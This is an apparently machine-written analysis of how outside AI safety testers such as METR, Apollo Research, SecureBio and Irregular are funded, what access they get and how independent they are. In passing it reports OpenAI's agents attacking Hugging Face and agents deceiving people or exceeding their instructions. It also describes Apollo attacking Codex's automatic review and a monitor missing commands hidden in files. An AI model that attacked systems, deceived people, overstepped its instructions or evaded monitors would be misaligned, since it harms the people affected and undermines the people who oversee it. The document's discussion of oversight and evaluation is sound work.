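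Public attention can make a developer want an outside investigation. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research planned a two-day investigation at OpenAI. They told OpenAI they had found gaps in the data, and the investigation grew to six days over three trips. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip. OpenAI could have refused the extra days, but the investigators could then have told the public that their evidence was incomplete.

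Attention may also have helped testers in their negotiations over embedded evaluators. A company that has publicly promised independent evaluators will be embarrassed if no respected tester accepts its terms. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

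Testers can increase this pressure by asking for the same terms. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A developer can replace one tester who insists on these conditions, but if all the respected testers insist, it has to accept them or choose an evaluator whose approval is worth less.

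Some organizations can do useful work with little help from developers. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, says that losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten Redwood's existence. He distinguishes organizations that produce new facts, for example by testing a model, from those that analyse existing evidence. The second kind needs less access, though it can't discover what a developer has left out of what it publishes.

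An outside organization can also mark a developer down for refusing to share information. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers' safety practices, initially gave Google a poor score on security partly because Google had disclosed so little. Shlegeris reports that some people at Google DeepMind then considered the ratings less credible. A low score gives a developer a reason to disclose more, but if staff know the score is wrong, they can easily dismiss it.

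### How much outside testing do developers report?

When a developer releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a document describing the model's abilities, risks and test results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 of these cards to the organizations responsible for them and to those organizations' funders.

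Developers carried out 68% of these evaluations themselves. Outside organizations carried out the other 166 or so, just over two per card. The same outside evaluators tended to appear in several developers' cards, and some took money from developers they were helping to evaluate.

The study also found that a small group of donors, companies and governments provided much of the evaluators' funding. Some concentration would occur by chance. If 20 grants came at random from ten funders, one or two funders would typically make four or more, and another would make none. But the study found significantly more concentration than chance would produce. A tester that loses one funder may therefore be left with only the same few organizations its competitors rely on.

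As the study acknowledges, these figures cover only what developers, evaluators and funders chose to disclose. Undisclosed fees would make testers look less dependent on developers than they are, and private evaluations left out of system cards would make outside testing look rarer than it is. Each evaluation also counts once, so a week of biological testing with hours of expert conversation may count the same as a short set of multiple-choice questions. The 68% is a useful measure of who does the testing reported in system cards, but it doesn't measure how much outside work influenced a decision to release a model.

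System cards also can't show how much of one tester's work involves a single developer. For METR, a list of its updates gives a rough answer. Between October 2025 and early November 2026, it includes ten reviews or tests of a particular developer's models or safety work, seven concerning Anthropic and three concerning OpenAI.

One way to measure this concentration is to square each developer's share of the work, add the squares, and divide 1 by the result:

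1 ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.7

METR's work on individual developers is therefore about as concentrated as if it were split evenly among 1.7 developers. The list omits the *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Google and Meta also gave METR access, and it counts a short summary the same as months of work. Still, METR would have published far fewer assessments if Anthropic had declined to take part.

For a paid tester, this calculation would ideally use each client's share of revenue. A tester that received 50%, 30% and 20% of its revenue from three clients would have the equivalent of 2.6 clients of equal size. Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular don't publish these shares, so outsiders can't do the calculation for them.

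### What can a developer withdraw besides money?

Money is the easiest form of support to replace, followed by free credits. The thief who stole METR's key used credits at a rate of about $10 million a year, and METR's own heavy use helped hide this. METR's legitimate use could therefore well be worth millions of dollars a year at list prices. With about $71 million in recent commitments, METR could buy a lot of model use, but a smaller tester might have to give up its longest agentic evaluations.

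Even a tester that pays full price may need a developer's permission for some tests. Developers generally forbid customers to ask for help with weapons or cyberattacks, but testers of dangerous capabilities have to ask for it, so a developer could close their accounts under its ordinary rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, meaning legal and contractual protection for researchers who test models in good faith and follow accepted practices.

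Money can't replace early access to a model, and it matters which version the tester receives. The forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement about GPT-4 testing. In it, the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, said it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning (extra training to bring out particular abilities) before it could reliably judge the model's dangerous capabilities. If a developer provides only an earlier version or doesn't allow fine-tuning, the tester may get results but be unable to draw a firm conclusion from them.

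Internal information is equally hard to replace. When METR reviewed Anthropic's first pilot report on sabotage risks in 2025, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. A tester can't learn from the public version of a model how the company monitors its own AI agents or whether staff follow its announced safety procedures. Most outside evaluations haven't included access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

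A developer can also prevent a tester from publishing its findings. Reuters saw a contract under which evaluators could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but in AI testing the confidential details may be the main evidence about a risk. Suppose a tester finds that a monitoring system misses any command hidden in a certain type of file. Attackers could use that detail, so the developer has a good reason to keep it secret, but readers need to know something about it to judge how serious the weakness is.

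A developer doesn't have to threaten to withdraw any of these things. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. A developer can also reduce access in ways that are hard to call retaliation, such as inviting the tester a few days later than last time, offering fewer interviews, or taking longer to answer questions.

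### Anthropic's three tiers

Developers used to set most of these terms privately. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and had begun talking to others, including Hugging Face. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing.

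| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Known example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge publicly | – |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on similar risks. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or, by default, the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for its rivals could leak the architecture, but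 says it will generally try to share such details when they matter enough.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. If METR considers a redaction excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted information. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope and limitations of its work.

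SecureBio has much weaker rights at the same company, Anthropic. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. OpenAI couldn't remove unfavourable results from SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5, but an approval requirement could let Anthropic block an entire report. A small tester may therefore have to accept quite different terms from two developers in the same year.

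Anthropic has not published an objection to any SecureBio finding, and SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a working relationship. This caution is reasonable, since an inexperienced evaluator could misunderstand a system or accidentally reveal a secret. However, Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review, so SecureBio knows that the company it is reviewing will decide whether to expand its role.

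Being in the highest tier also costs METR money. At the earlier illustrative figure of $493,700 per researcher, a full-time team of six would cost about $3 million a year. METR doesn't charge Anthropic, one of the world's most valuable startups, for the work, so METR's donors are in effect paying for an extra risk assessment team inside the company.

The team also requires scarce staff. One of the people who spoke to Reuters said the measures under discussion included barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Under such a rule, METR would need 24 people, nearly all its technical staff, to put a team of six inside each of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

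According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. This protects Anthropic's information, but it prevents METR's other specialists from checking the team's reasoning. The team's six members may have to resolve many of their disagreements with Anthropic on their own.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to placing government examiners inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison isn't perfect. A bank examiner works for a regulator, and the bank can't choose the examiner or end the visit, whereas Anthropic chose METR and SecureBio and decided which tier each would enter.

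### Who accepts payment from developers?

The testers have different policies on money from developers. The policies in the table come from the testers' own statements. The names of Irregular's clients come from press reports and, in Anthropic's case, from Anthropic itself.

| Tester | From developers | Other money | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Access and free credits, but no payment | Donations and a small European contract | Value of the credits from each developer |
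| Apollo Research | Generally a market-rate fee | Investors, other clients and some philanthropy | Which developers pay, how much, and their shares of revenue |
| SecureBio | Costs for some evaluations and nothing for others | Mainly grants, plus government contracts | Total payments from each developer |
| Irregular | Fees from clients including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | $80 million from investors | Fee for each evaluation and each client's share of revenue |

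These policies leave some large gaps. Readers of a SecureBio report should be able to learn whether a developer funded the work, but not whether that developer provided 2% or 40% of SecureBio's income from testing. A client that provided half of Apollo's revenue would have a great deal of influence over Apollo's future, even if the fees didn't depend on results.

Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models, and Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. As one of the world's largest consultancies, Accenture could survive losing Anthropic far more easily than a tester with 35 staff. But it also has a commercial reason to want the partnership to succeed, so it may not be more impartial than a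 small tester.

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators exclude anyone who holds shares in the company or depends on it financially or operationally. Financial dependence is fairly easy to define, for example as getting more than a fifth of one's income from the company. Operational dependence is harder to avoid, as with METR's embedded team, which can't work without Anthropic's computers, building and permission.

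### Does refusing payment make a tester independent?

METR says it refuses payment because independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and helps keep its results accurate. It doesn't have to worry that a harsh report will lose it a contract it needs to pay salaries. It has also tightened its rules to exclude gifts from employees of frontier developers. Previously, it was willing to accept gifts from many of these employees, as long as they made up less than half its funding.

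METR's record somewhat supports its argument. METR (2026) publicly criticized Anthropic's risk report, but this evidently didn't end the relationship. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access than any of its other evaluators.

But METR had disputed only Anthropic's reasoning, not its conclusion that the risk was very low. A finding that Anthropic should delay an important model would hurt the company much more, and would be a harder test of its willingness to keep inviting METR back. We also can't tell from one good outcome how METR would have behaved if it had expected to lose access.

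Critics of this view argue that access can influence a tester as effectively as a fee. Chowdhury's warning about access applies to METR as much as to Irregular. METR has told potential donors that it was not immune to conflicting incentives, and cited free access to models as an example. Refusing a fee doesn't remove these incentives, though that doesn't show whether they have softened any findings.

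A comment on Shlegeris's post compares testers to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. It argues that Andersen stayed quiet because Enron was too big a client to lose. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. The firm could have managed without Enron, but the partners who handled the account depended on it much more.

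A tester that takes no money from a developer could still depend on it. If Anthropic ended its arrangement with METR, METR would still have its donors, but six of its researchers would lose the work they had joined the embedded team to do, along with the informal contacts and knowledge that made them useful. METR can reduce the resulting pressure on the team by having people outside it review its conclusions, as far as the secrecy rules allow, and by moving staff to other projects after a fixed time.

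Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can promote even a tester's completely honest findings by choosing which ones to feature in their system cards and which testers to give access. An alarming result may help a developer by making its model seem powerful. If the public comes to see evaluations as part of developers' publicity, it may distrust even a tester that never took money from them.

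Refusing payment from developers also limits who can do the work. METR can refuse because donors have promised it tens of millions of dullars, and because developers still want its opinion. A new tester without rich donors may be unable to operate without charging developers. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* accepts that financial dependence undermines oversight, but argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support all the assessments needed.

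A fee might strengthen a tester's position in one respect, because a paying client usually signs a contract. The contract could guarantee at least two weeks of early access, or require the developer to pay if it cancels. METR had no such formal commitments in its early work with developers, though it thought they were important. Its embedded team now has binding terms with Anthropic, although it doesn't charge for its work. A tester therefore doesn't have to charge a fee to negotiate guaranteed access and the right to publish, but a developer can still refuse to renew the agreement.

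## What happens when a major donor or client leaves?

Losing a major donor or client can force a tester to close, which is more serious than losing the particular evaluations that depend on a developer's cooperation. The tester still has to cover the same salaries and rent, so it must find another source of money, spend its savings or do less. Several organizations in and around AI safety have lost a major donor or client since 2022, although few of them were testers.

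### Who pays METR and Epoch AI

METR has raised money in two large rounds. The first came in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by TED that includes the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation. METR's share, about $17 million, would have covered roughly two years of spending at its 2024 rate. But the Audacious Project chooses new projects every year, according to METR's announcement, so METR couldn't count on a second gift.

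The second round, in 2026, was four times as large. Business Standard reports commitments of around $71 million over six months. Based on estimates from METR's 2024 return, a staff of 35 would cost $10 million to $19 million a year, so $71 million might last four to seven years. It would probably run out sooner, because METR now pays new researchers more and wants to grow. Commitments are also promises, so their value depends on when the donors pay and what conditions they set. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the figure to get "annualized" commitments of $142 million, but METR can't expect every six months of fundraising to go this well.

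METR names more than fifteen donors, and they seem varied. They include several foundations, the UK's AI Security Institute, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and Dylan Field, who co-founded the software company Figma. But METR doesn't give amounts, so one donor could provide most of the money.

Epoch AI does publish amounts. The gifts on its donor list add up to $50.1 million since June 2022, and Coefficient Giving provided $47.8 million of that, or 96%. The list leaves out donations under $70,000, one gift of unstated size and all client fees, so Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income is lower. Even so, the other listed donors could not replace Coefficient's funding, since they gave $2.2 million in more than four years, less than a tenth of Coefficient's October 2026 grant alone.

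Coefficient has also been SecureBio's main known donor, and it helped start Apollo Research. A change in its priorities could affect several testers in the same year. METR is less exposed, since it doesn't name Coefficient among its donors.

### The donations METR can't accept

METR's ban on donations from employees of frontier developers protects its independence, but METR has given up more potential funding as those employees have grown wealthier. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* When it went public later that year, investors valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

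Anthropic's employees may have pledged shares worth about $23 billion to charity, and the company may add another $53 billion, according to TechCrunch estimates cited in UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Anthropic adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee gives, and one for each share newer employees give. A $1 million gift from a longer-serving employee could therefore be worth $4 million to a charity free to accept it. One-thousandth of the combined total, or $76 million, would be more than METR raised in its record six months.

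METR is giving up much less than the whole sum, because most of the money would have gone to other causes. The total also depends on Anthropic's share price and on employees keeping their promises, and many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. METR might even benefit indirectly, since a donor who now supports several AI safety groups could give it more if she knew that Anthropic's employees would fund the others.

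Some of the Anthropic employees' money could also reach METR through pooled funds, which combine many people's gifts and let the fund's managers choose who gets them. METR receives grants from such funds. Coefficient Giving now runs similar ones and invites people who can give more than $250,000 a year to join, Transformer reports. If an Anthropic employee gave to a pooled fund and its managers chose to support METR, METR would be spending her money even though she hadn't directed the gift. To avoid this, METR would have to ask each fund to keep such donations separate.

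### The collapse of FTX's charities

The worst funding shock in AI safety so far came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. Its Future Fund started in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. It had made about $100 million in grants when FTX collapsed in November, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants, as Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported.

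Charities that had already received their money could lose it too. When a company goes bankrupt, the people managing its remaining assets can try to recover some of its earlier gifts to pay its creditors. Effective Ventures, which housed many projects in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each donation), agreed to return everything it had received from FTX in 2022. *EV updates* gives the amount as $26,786,503.

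The Alignment Research Center had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022, when METR was still a team inside it. The center's *Funding from FTX* says that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that the center would set the full amount aside. This was relatively easy because the center had not spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. In the same month, Open Philanthropy gave the center a general grant of exactly $1.25 million. The matching amounts suggest that this grant replaced FTX's, but they may be a coincidence.

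Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong, had already spent or committed its FTX money when the fraud came to light. It had run out of cash by early 2023 and was in debt until about the third quarter. It asked its two largest remaining funders for money to return to FTX's creditors, and one of them, Open Philanthropy, declined.

*Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, a post about Open Philanthropy's plans, explained that the funder still expected to spend billions of dollars over the coming decades but would need to raise its standard for grants meant to improve the long-term future, including those for AI safety. A charity that relied on both funders had lost one and had to compete harder for money from the other.

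A fall in Anthropic's share price would shrink future donations from its employees, and testers that had hired staff in expectation of that money would have to cut back. But Jeff Kaufman, who leads SecureBio's disease-detection work, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations from employees who had earned their shares honestly, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. Testers would therefore avoid the clawbacks that ruined the finances of some FTX grantees who had already spent their grants.

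The head of one animal charity told KSL that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any single funder. Epoch's accounts show how hard that is when one funder gives far more than anyone else. Epoch could make its income look more balanced by turning down part of Coefficient's grant, but it would then have less money.

### When a client stops the work

Clients can suddenly stop work for reasons unrelated to money. Anthropic, for example, paused outside cyber evaluations after the incidents at Irregular. It had resumed them by 31 August 2026, so the pause probably lasted no more than about six weeks.

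Neither company has published what the pause cost Irregular. Six weeks of work for a client that pays $2 million a year is worth about $230,000, which a tester with a few million dollars in savings can absorb. But nobody knows at the start whether a pause will last six weeks or six months, and the tester has to keep paying its specialists during the pause because it would struggle to rehire them when work resumed.

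Anthropic's pause also covered every organization that tested its unreleased models for cyber capabilities, including any that had done nothing wrong. A careful tester can therefore lose income because of a competitor's mistake. If its other clients are also AI companies, they may pause at the same time in response to the same incident.

### Has a tester ever run out of money?

There is no well-known case of a frontier AI tester closing for lack of money. METR and Apollo Research each left the charity that had housed it, and both kept working. Some businesses that test AI systems have found buyers. For example, the networking equipment maker Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, but Robust Intelligence mainly protected business customers' AI systems and didn't examine frontier models for catastrophic risks.

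This record offers limited reassurance because most testers are only a few years old and have operated while investment in AI and donations to AI safety were growing quickly. A project with three people and a fiscal sponsor could also close without anyone outside the field noticing. A tester in financial trouble may shrink, take on different work or merge with a larger organization long before it has to close.

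An organization can survive a year with almost no recorded income if it has enough saved. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be untrustworthy, reported income of about $22,000 and spending of about $2.9 million on its 2024 tax return, and it was still operating in 2026. Most likely, it recorded a large grant in an earlier year and spent the money in 2024, so the low income isn't evidence that a donor left.

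### An invented tester loses its payers

A hypothetical example shows how quickly losing a donor or client could become dangerous. A tester spends $10 million a year and takes in the same amount, with $4 million from donor A, $3 million from client B, $2 million from client C, and $1 million from one other payer. It has $5 million in usable reserves. B is a developer, and in some versions of the example it also gives the tester free credits that would cost $3 million a year to replace.

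The table shows the runway after different losses, if the tester doesn't cut its spending or find a new donor or client. The last column repeats the calculation for a tester that has the same $5 million in the bank but may spend only $3 million of it freely.

| What the tester loses | Yearly gap | Runway with $5M usable | Runway with $3M usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | $2M | 30 months | 18 months |
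| B's fee | $3M | 20 months | 12 months |
| A | $4M | 15 months | 9 months |
| B's fee and free credits | $6M | 10 months | 6 months |
| A and B's fee | $7M | 8.6 months | 5.1 months |
| A, B's fee and free credits | $10M | 6 months | 3.6 months |

If B provides credits as well as a fee, losing B is worse than losing A, even though A is the largest payer, with 40% of the income.

The runway also has to last until replacement funding arrives. Suppose a large foundation needs nine months to consider a proposal, agree terms and send the money. A tester with $5 million could lose A, apply to the foundation and still have $2 million left when the grant arrived. With $3 million, it would run out of money on the day the grant was due, and a delay of a few weeks would leave it unable to pay its staff.

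In practice, it would have to stop earlier, because a responsible employer keeps enough money to pay final wages, unused holiday, some severance and the rest of the lease. If these came to $1 million, the tester with $5 million would have 12 months after losing A instead of 15, and the one with $3 million would have six instead of nine.

An FTX-style collapse would be far worse. If A went bankrupt and its creditors recovered the $4 million it had given over the previous year, the tester with $5 million would have $1 million left. With a continuing gap of $4 million a year, that would last three months. The tester with $3 million would owe more than it could freely spend.

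Even if the tester survived the loss of A, it would depend much more on its clients, without having won any new business from them. B and C provided half its income before and would now provide five-sixths of it, with B alone providing half.

### Payers who might leave together

The formula that measured METR's concentration on a few developers also works for payers. In the invented example, it gives:

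1 ÷ (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 3.3

The tester's four payers therefore provide about as much diversity as 3.3 payers of equal size. Epoch's nine listed donors have an effective number of about 1.1.

This calculation assumes that one payer's departure tells us nothing about whether the others will leave. That's often wrong. Suppose donor A's fortune is in AI shares, and B and C are AI developers. A crash in the AI industry could make all three cut their spending. If we treat them as a single payer with 90% of the income, the effective number falls to 1.2:

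1 ÷ (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.2

The tester would lose $9 million a year and have less than seven months to respond, even before paying for any lost credits.

Most payers are neither completely independent nor certain to leave together. If they all have the same chance of leaving, and every pair has the same correlation *ρ* (0 if their departures are unrelated, 1 if they always leave together), the effective number becomes:

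1 ÷ (*S* + *ρ*(1 − *S*))

*S* is the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.3 in the example. The effective number drops from 3.3 to 2.3 with a correlation of 0.2, and to 1.5 with a correlation of 0.5.

Under this formula, adding donors helps only up to a point. As a tester adds small payers, *S* approaches zero and the effective number approaches 1 ÷ *ρ*. With a correlation of 0.5, a tester with a thousand donors would be no safer than one with two independent donors of equal size. One government contract, or one foundation whose money comes from farmland, could help more than ten more donors from the AI industry.

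Nobody has enough data to estimate *ρ* for real testers, but some links between their sources of income are easy to see. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple who provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, put a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit. According to Protos, Forbes estimated that the stake could be as much as 0.8% of the company, which would be worth $12 billion at Anthropic's listing price. The couple's main foundation, Good Ventures, reported $10.1 billion in assets in its latest available tax filing. A fall in AI shares could therefore hurt both the developers that pay testers and the largest donor to several testers.

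When a tester loses donors, the organizations it works with can also be affected. Epoch AI says it worked with METR in 2025 on a software engineering benchmark. If METR's donors left, Epoch could lose a partner and possibly some income.

If a tester had a serious leak or containment failure, all its donors and clients would reconsider their support at once, however different their sources of money. Losing one donor or client could also make others more likely to leave, even if they were happy with the tester's work. A foundation may not want to give $1 million to a tester that could close within a year, and a developer may not want to start a long project with it.

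### What the tester cuts first

A tester that loses a major donor or client will usually stop hiring first, because nobody loses a job and the decision is easy to reverse. It can then postpone new tasks, pay fewer people to attempt existing ones, and run each test fewer times. These cuts make the results less reliable in ways that outsiders may not notice. For example, a report can still give a success rate if the tester cuts the runs from eight to two, but on a single task that a model completes half the time, the typical error roughly doubles, from 18 to 35 percentage points.

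Other costs are much harder to cut. The tester can't save much on security without risking its access to unreleased models. In the earlier example, fixed security costs were $1 million a year, which is 10% of a $10 million budget but nearly 17% of a $6 million one. The tester may also have to keep paying for an office until the lease ends.

Most of the savings eventually have to come from staff. Suppose the invented tester spends $6 million a year on 20 employees, $2.5 million on computing and outside specialists, and $1.5 million on security, rent and other overheads. To make up for the loss of A, it has to save $4 million a year. Halving its spending on computing and specialists would save only $1.25 million, so it would also have to cut nine of its 20 jobs.

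Those nine people may have been doing work that other payers wanted. If one of them ran the biological tests that C was paying for, the organization could also lose C's $2 million and then need another round of cuts. Managers will try to protect the staff who work for paying clients, so research that no client has ordered will suffer most.

Waiting for a new donor before cutting spending uses up money. If the tester with $5 million lost A and cut its annual spending by $2 million three months later, it would last 27 months from the loss. If it made the same cut after nine months, it would last 21. But if a new donor appeared in month six, a tester that had cut early would need to replace people it had dismissed, probably at higher salaries.

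### Why staff leave before the money runs out

A researcher who learns that her employer has 15 months of money left has reason to leave early. She can look for work while she still has a salary and before her colleagues apply for the same jobs. If she moves to a developer, she also starts earning shares sooner.

The best researchers can usually find other jobs most easily, so they may be the first to leave. Each departure gives the remaining staff more work and another reason to doubt that the organization will recover.

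Foreign staff face extra pressure to leave early. People on an H-1B visa normally have at most 60 days after losing a job to find another employer, change their visa status or leave the United States. Someone who also has to enter the visa lottery before she can join a company can't safely wait until the testing organization announces layoffs.

The tester could pay people to stay. If its 20 employees earn an average of $240,000, offering each of them three months' extra pay for staying a year would cost $1.2 million. After losing A, a tester with $5 million would have a runway of about 11 months instead of 15. This might be worthwhile if the alternative was losing the only person who could run an important test, but the tester would run out of money sooner if no new donor appeared.

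Managers also have to decide how much to tell staff. If they announce the loss immediately, some staff will start looking for jobs that week. If they keep quiet and staff find out from someone else, more may leave, and those who stay may not believe the next reassurance. Hiding its finances from employees is especially awkward for an organization whose job is to find out what companies aren't telling the public.

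### Which evaluations would disappear?

A tester loses early access to a developer's models when that developer withdraws. If a donor withdraws, the tester may keep its paid contracts but drop public-interest work that no single client wants to buy.

Donors make possible work such as METR's spring 2026 study of the internal AI agents of four competing companies. For its report, METR used four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. It also collected reports of agents deceiving people or exceeding their instructions. Anthropic might pay for a test of Claude, but it has much less reason to pay for a study of agents at Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its rivals might not cooperate if it did.

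If METR closed, other testers would also lose support for some of their tools. METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, a test in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. METR also publicly released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations, which at least one government unit has used. Others could keep using the published code, but they would have to find someone else to maintain it.

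Unpublished tasks are more likely to be lost. In the earlier hypothetical budget, a tester spent $1.29 million on writing tasks and measuring how people performed on them. If the tester closed, another organization could take over this material only if the contracts allowed it and someone had time to explain how everything worked. Otherwise the other organization would have to start again, and nobody could fairly compare the next models with the ones already tested.

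A new donor can't fully make up for a gap in testing. If a tester stopped work in March and reopened in September, it might be unable to study faults that existed only in the internal models or safeguards an AI company used that summer.

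## Does the need for money change what testers do?

A tester that loses a donor can often survive by finding other money, but it may have to do different work to get it. Over several years this can lead to mission drift, in which an organization moves away from its stated purpose and towards what brings in money. This can happen without anyone choosing it. A nonprofit that used to choose its own research may start doing the research that clients request, or a testing company may find that one of its products earns more than all its tests.

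Money could change a tester's work in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| How the work could change | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Paid work crowds out research | Staff spend less time on questions they chose and more on clients' orders |
| The tester softens findings to keep a client | Private drafts are harsher than published reports, or paid testers rate a model as safer than unpaid testers do |
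| A product becomes the main business | Product staff and revenue grow while testing shrinks or stalls |
| Donors or investors steer priorities | Projects start or stop when a funder's interests change, or the tester avoids topics that a funder would dislike |

Testers publish very little of this, so outsiders have to work mainly from lists of publications, staff pages and what testers admit about themselves.

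### Does paid work crowd out research?

Suppose a tester has six researchers, and each paid evaluation takes four of them three weeks. Eight evaluations a year take up about a third of the team's time. If developers release models twice as often and the tester accepts every job, evaluations take up about two-thirds, leaving a third for research that no client ordered.

METR is a useful comparison because it accepts no payment for its assessments. It lists eleven assessments for 2025. Nine tested particular models, and METR did three of those, all on Chinese models, without the developers' involvement. It lists seven for January to September 2026, all done in partnership with developers. Only two of the seven tested particular models. The other five reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments or investigated how AI agents behave inside companies.

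METR's assessments therefore came to rely more on developers' cooperation, even though developers paid nothing for them. METR had a good reason for the change, since outsiders can't study a company's internal agents without the company's help. It also kept doing its own research, such as the NanoGPT study. But if a paid tester's record had changed the same way, critics would probably have blamed the fees.

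Apollo Research, which generally does charge developers, moved in the opposite direction in May 2026, when it announced that evaluations had become its "second priority", behind what it calls the Science of Scheming, the study of whether and how scheming will arise in future models. If paid evaluations had been crowding out research, Apollo would more likely have put evaluations first. Its product and new legal form are better evidence of mission drift.

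### Apollo becomes a company

Apollo Research began in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor and raised the possibility of becoming a company that same year. On 20 January 2026, it announced that it was leaving the sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, mainly because demand for its evaluations and research was growing quickly and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Apollo also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

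Apollo raised a seed round, a startup's first substantial sale of shares, to pay for a product team. The venture capital firm 50Y led the round, and the nine other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors had offered more than it needed but did not say how much it raised. Donors were to keep funding part of its governance work and some of its research.

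Donors had helped pay for the intellectual property that the new company bought from the nonprofit, so if the outside valuation was $1 million too low, Apollo's shareholders in effect received $1 million of charitable money. Apollo's announcement doesn't include the price, so readers can't judge whether it was fair. Apollo had not decided what would happen to the nonprofit, but suggested that its remaining money might support the wider field of evaluations.

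Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting rapid AI progress. The board had three seats in January, so he would have had a third of the votes if each director had one. On a board of five, the mission directors' share would fall to a fifth, because the second would join only when a sixth seat was added.

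The other directors could therefore outvote the mission directors at any board size Apollo described. The announcement doesn't mention a veto over closing the evaluation team or selling the company, although Apollo said it was working on further safeguards. A sale matters because startup investors usually expect to sell their shares one day, and a buyer might want the product without the research.

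### What Apollo did with the money

Watcher, Apollo's monitor for coding agents, has two parts. One blocks dangerous actions or redirects the agent as it works, and the other records what agents do so engineers can study the agents' failures. By December 2026, Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* claimed that Watcher was monitoring "trillions of agent tokens a month" for fast-growing startups and multinational companies.

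That number may be less impressive than it sounds, because agents reread their history at every step. The agent in the earlier cost example read about 160 million tokens over 400 steps. If Apollo counts repeated text, one customer with a thousand engineers, each running one such agent per working day, would produce over three trillion tokens a month. Apollo doesn't give Watcher's revenue.

Apollo continued its other work. In October it published lessons from attacking the automatic review in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to find weaknesses. In November it argued that policymakers need to see how far developers are handing decisions over to AI. In December it published a research paper on why training makes some traits more common in models. Apollo Research's *Our blog* also lists three posts about embedded evaluators within three days in the autumn. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn,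 testified to the US Senate about scheming.

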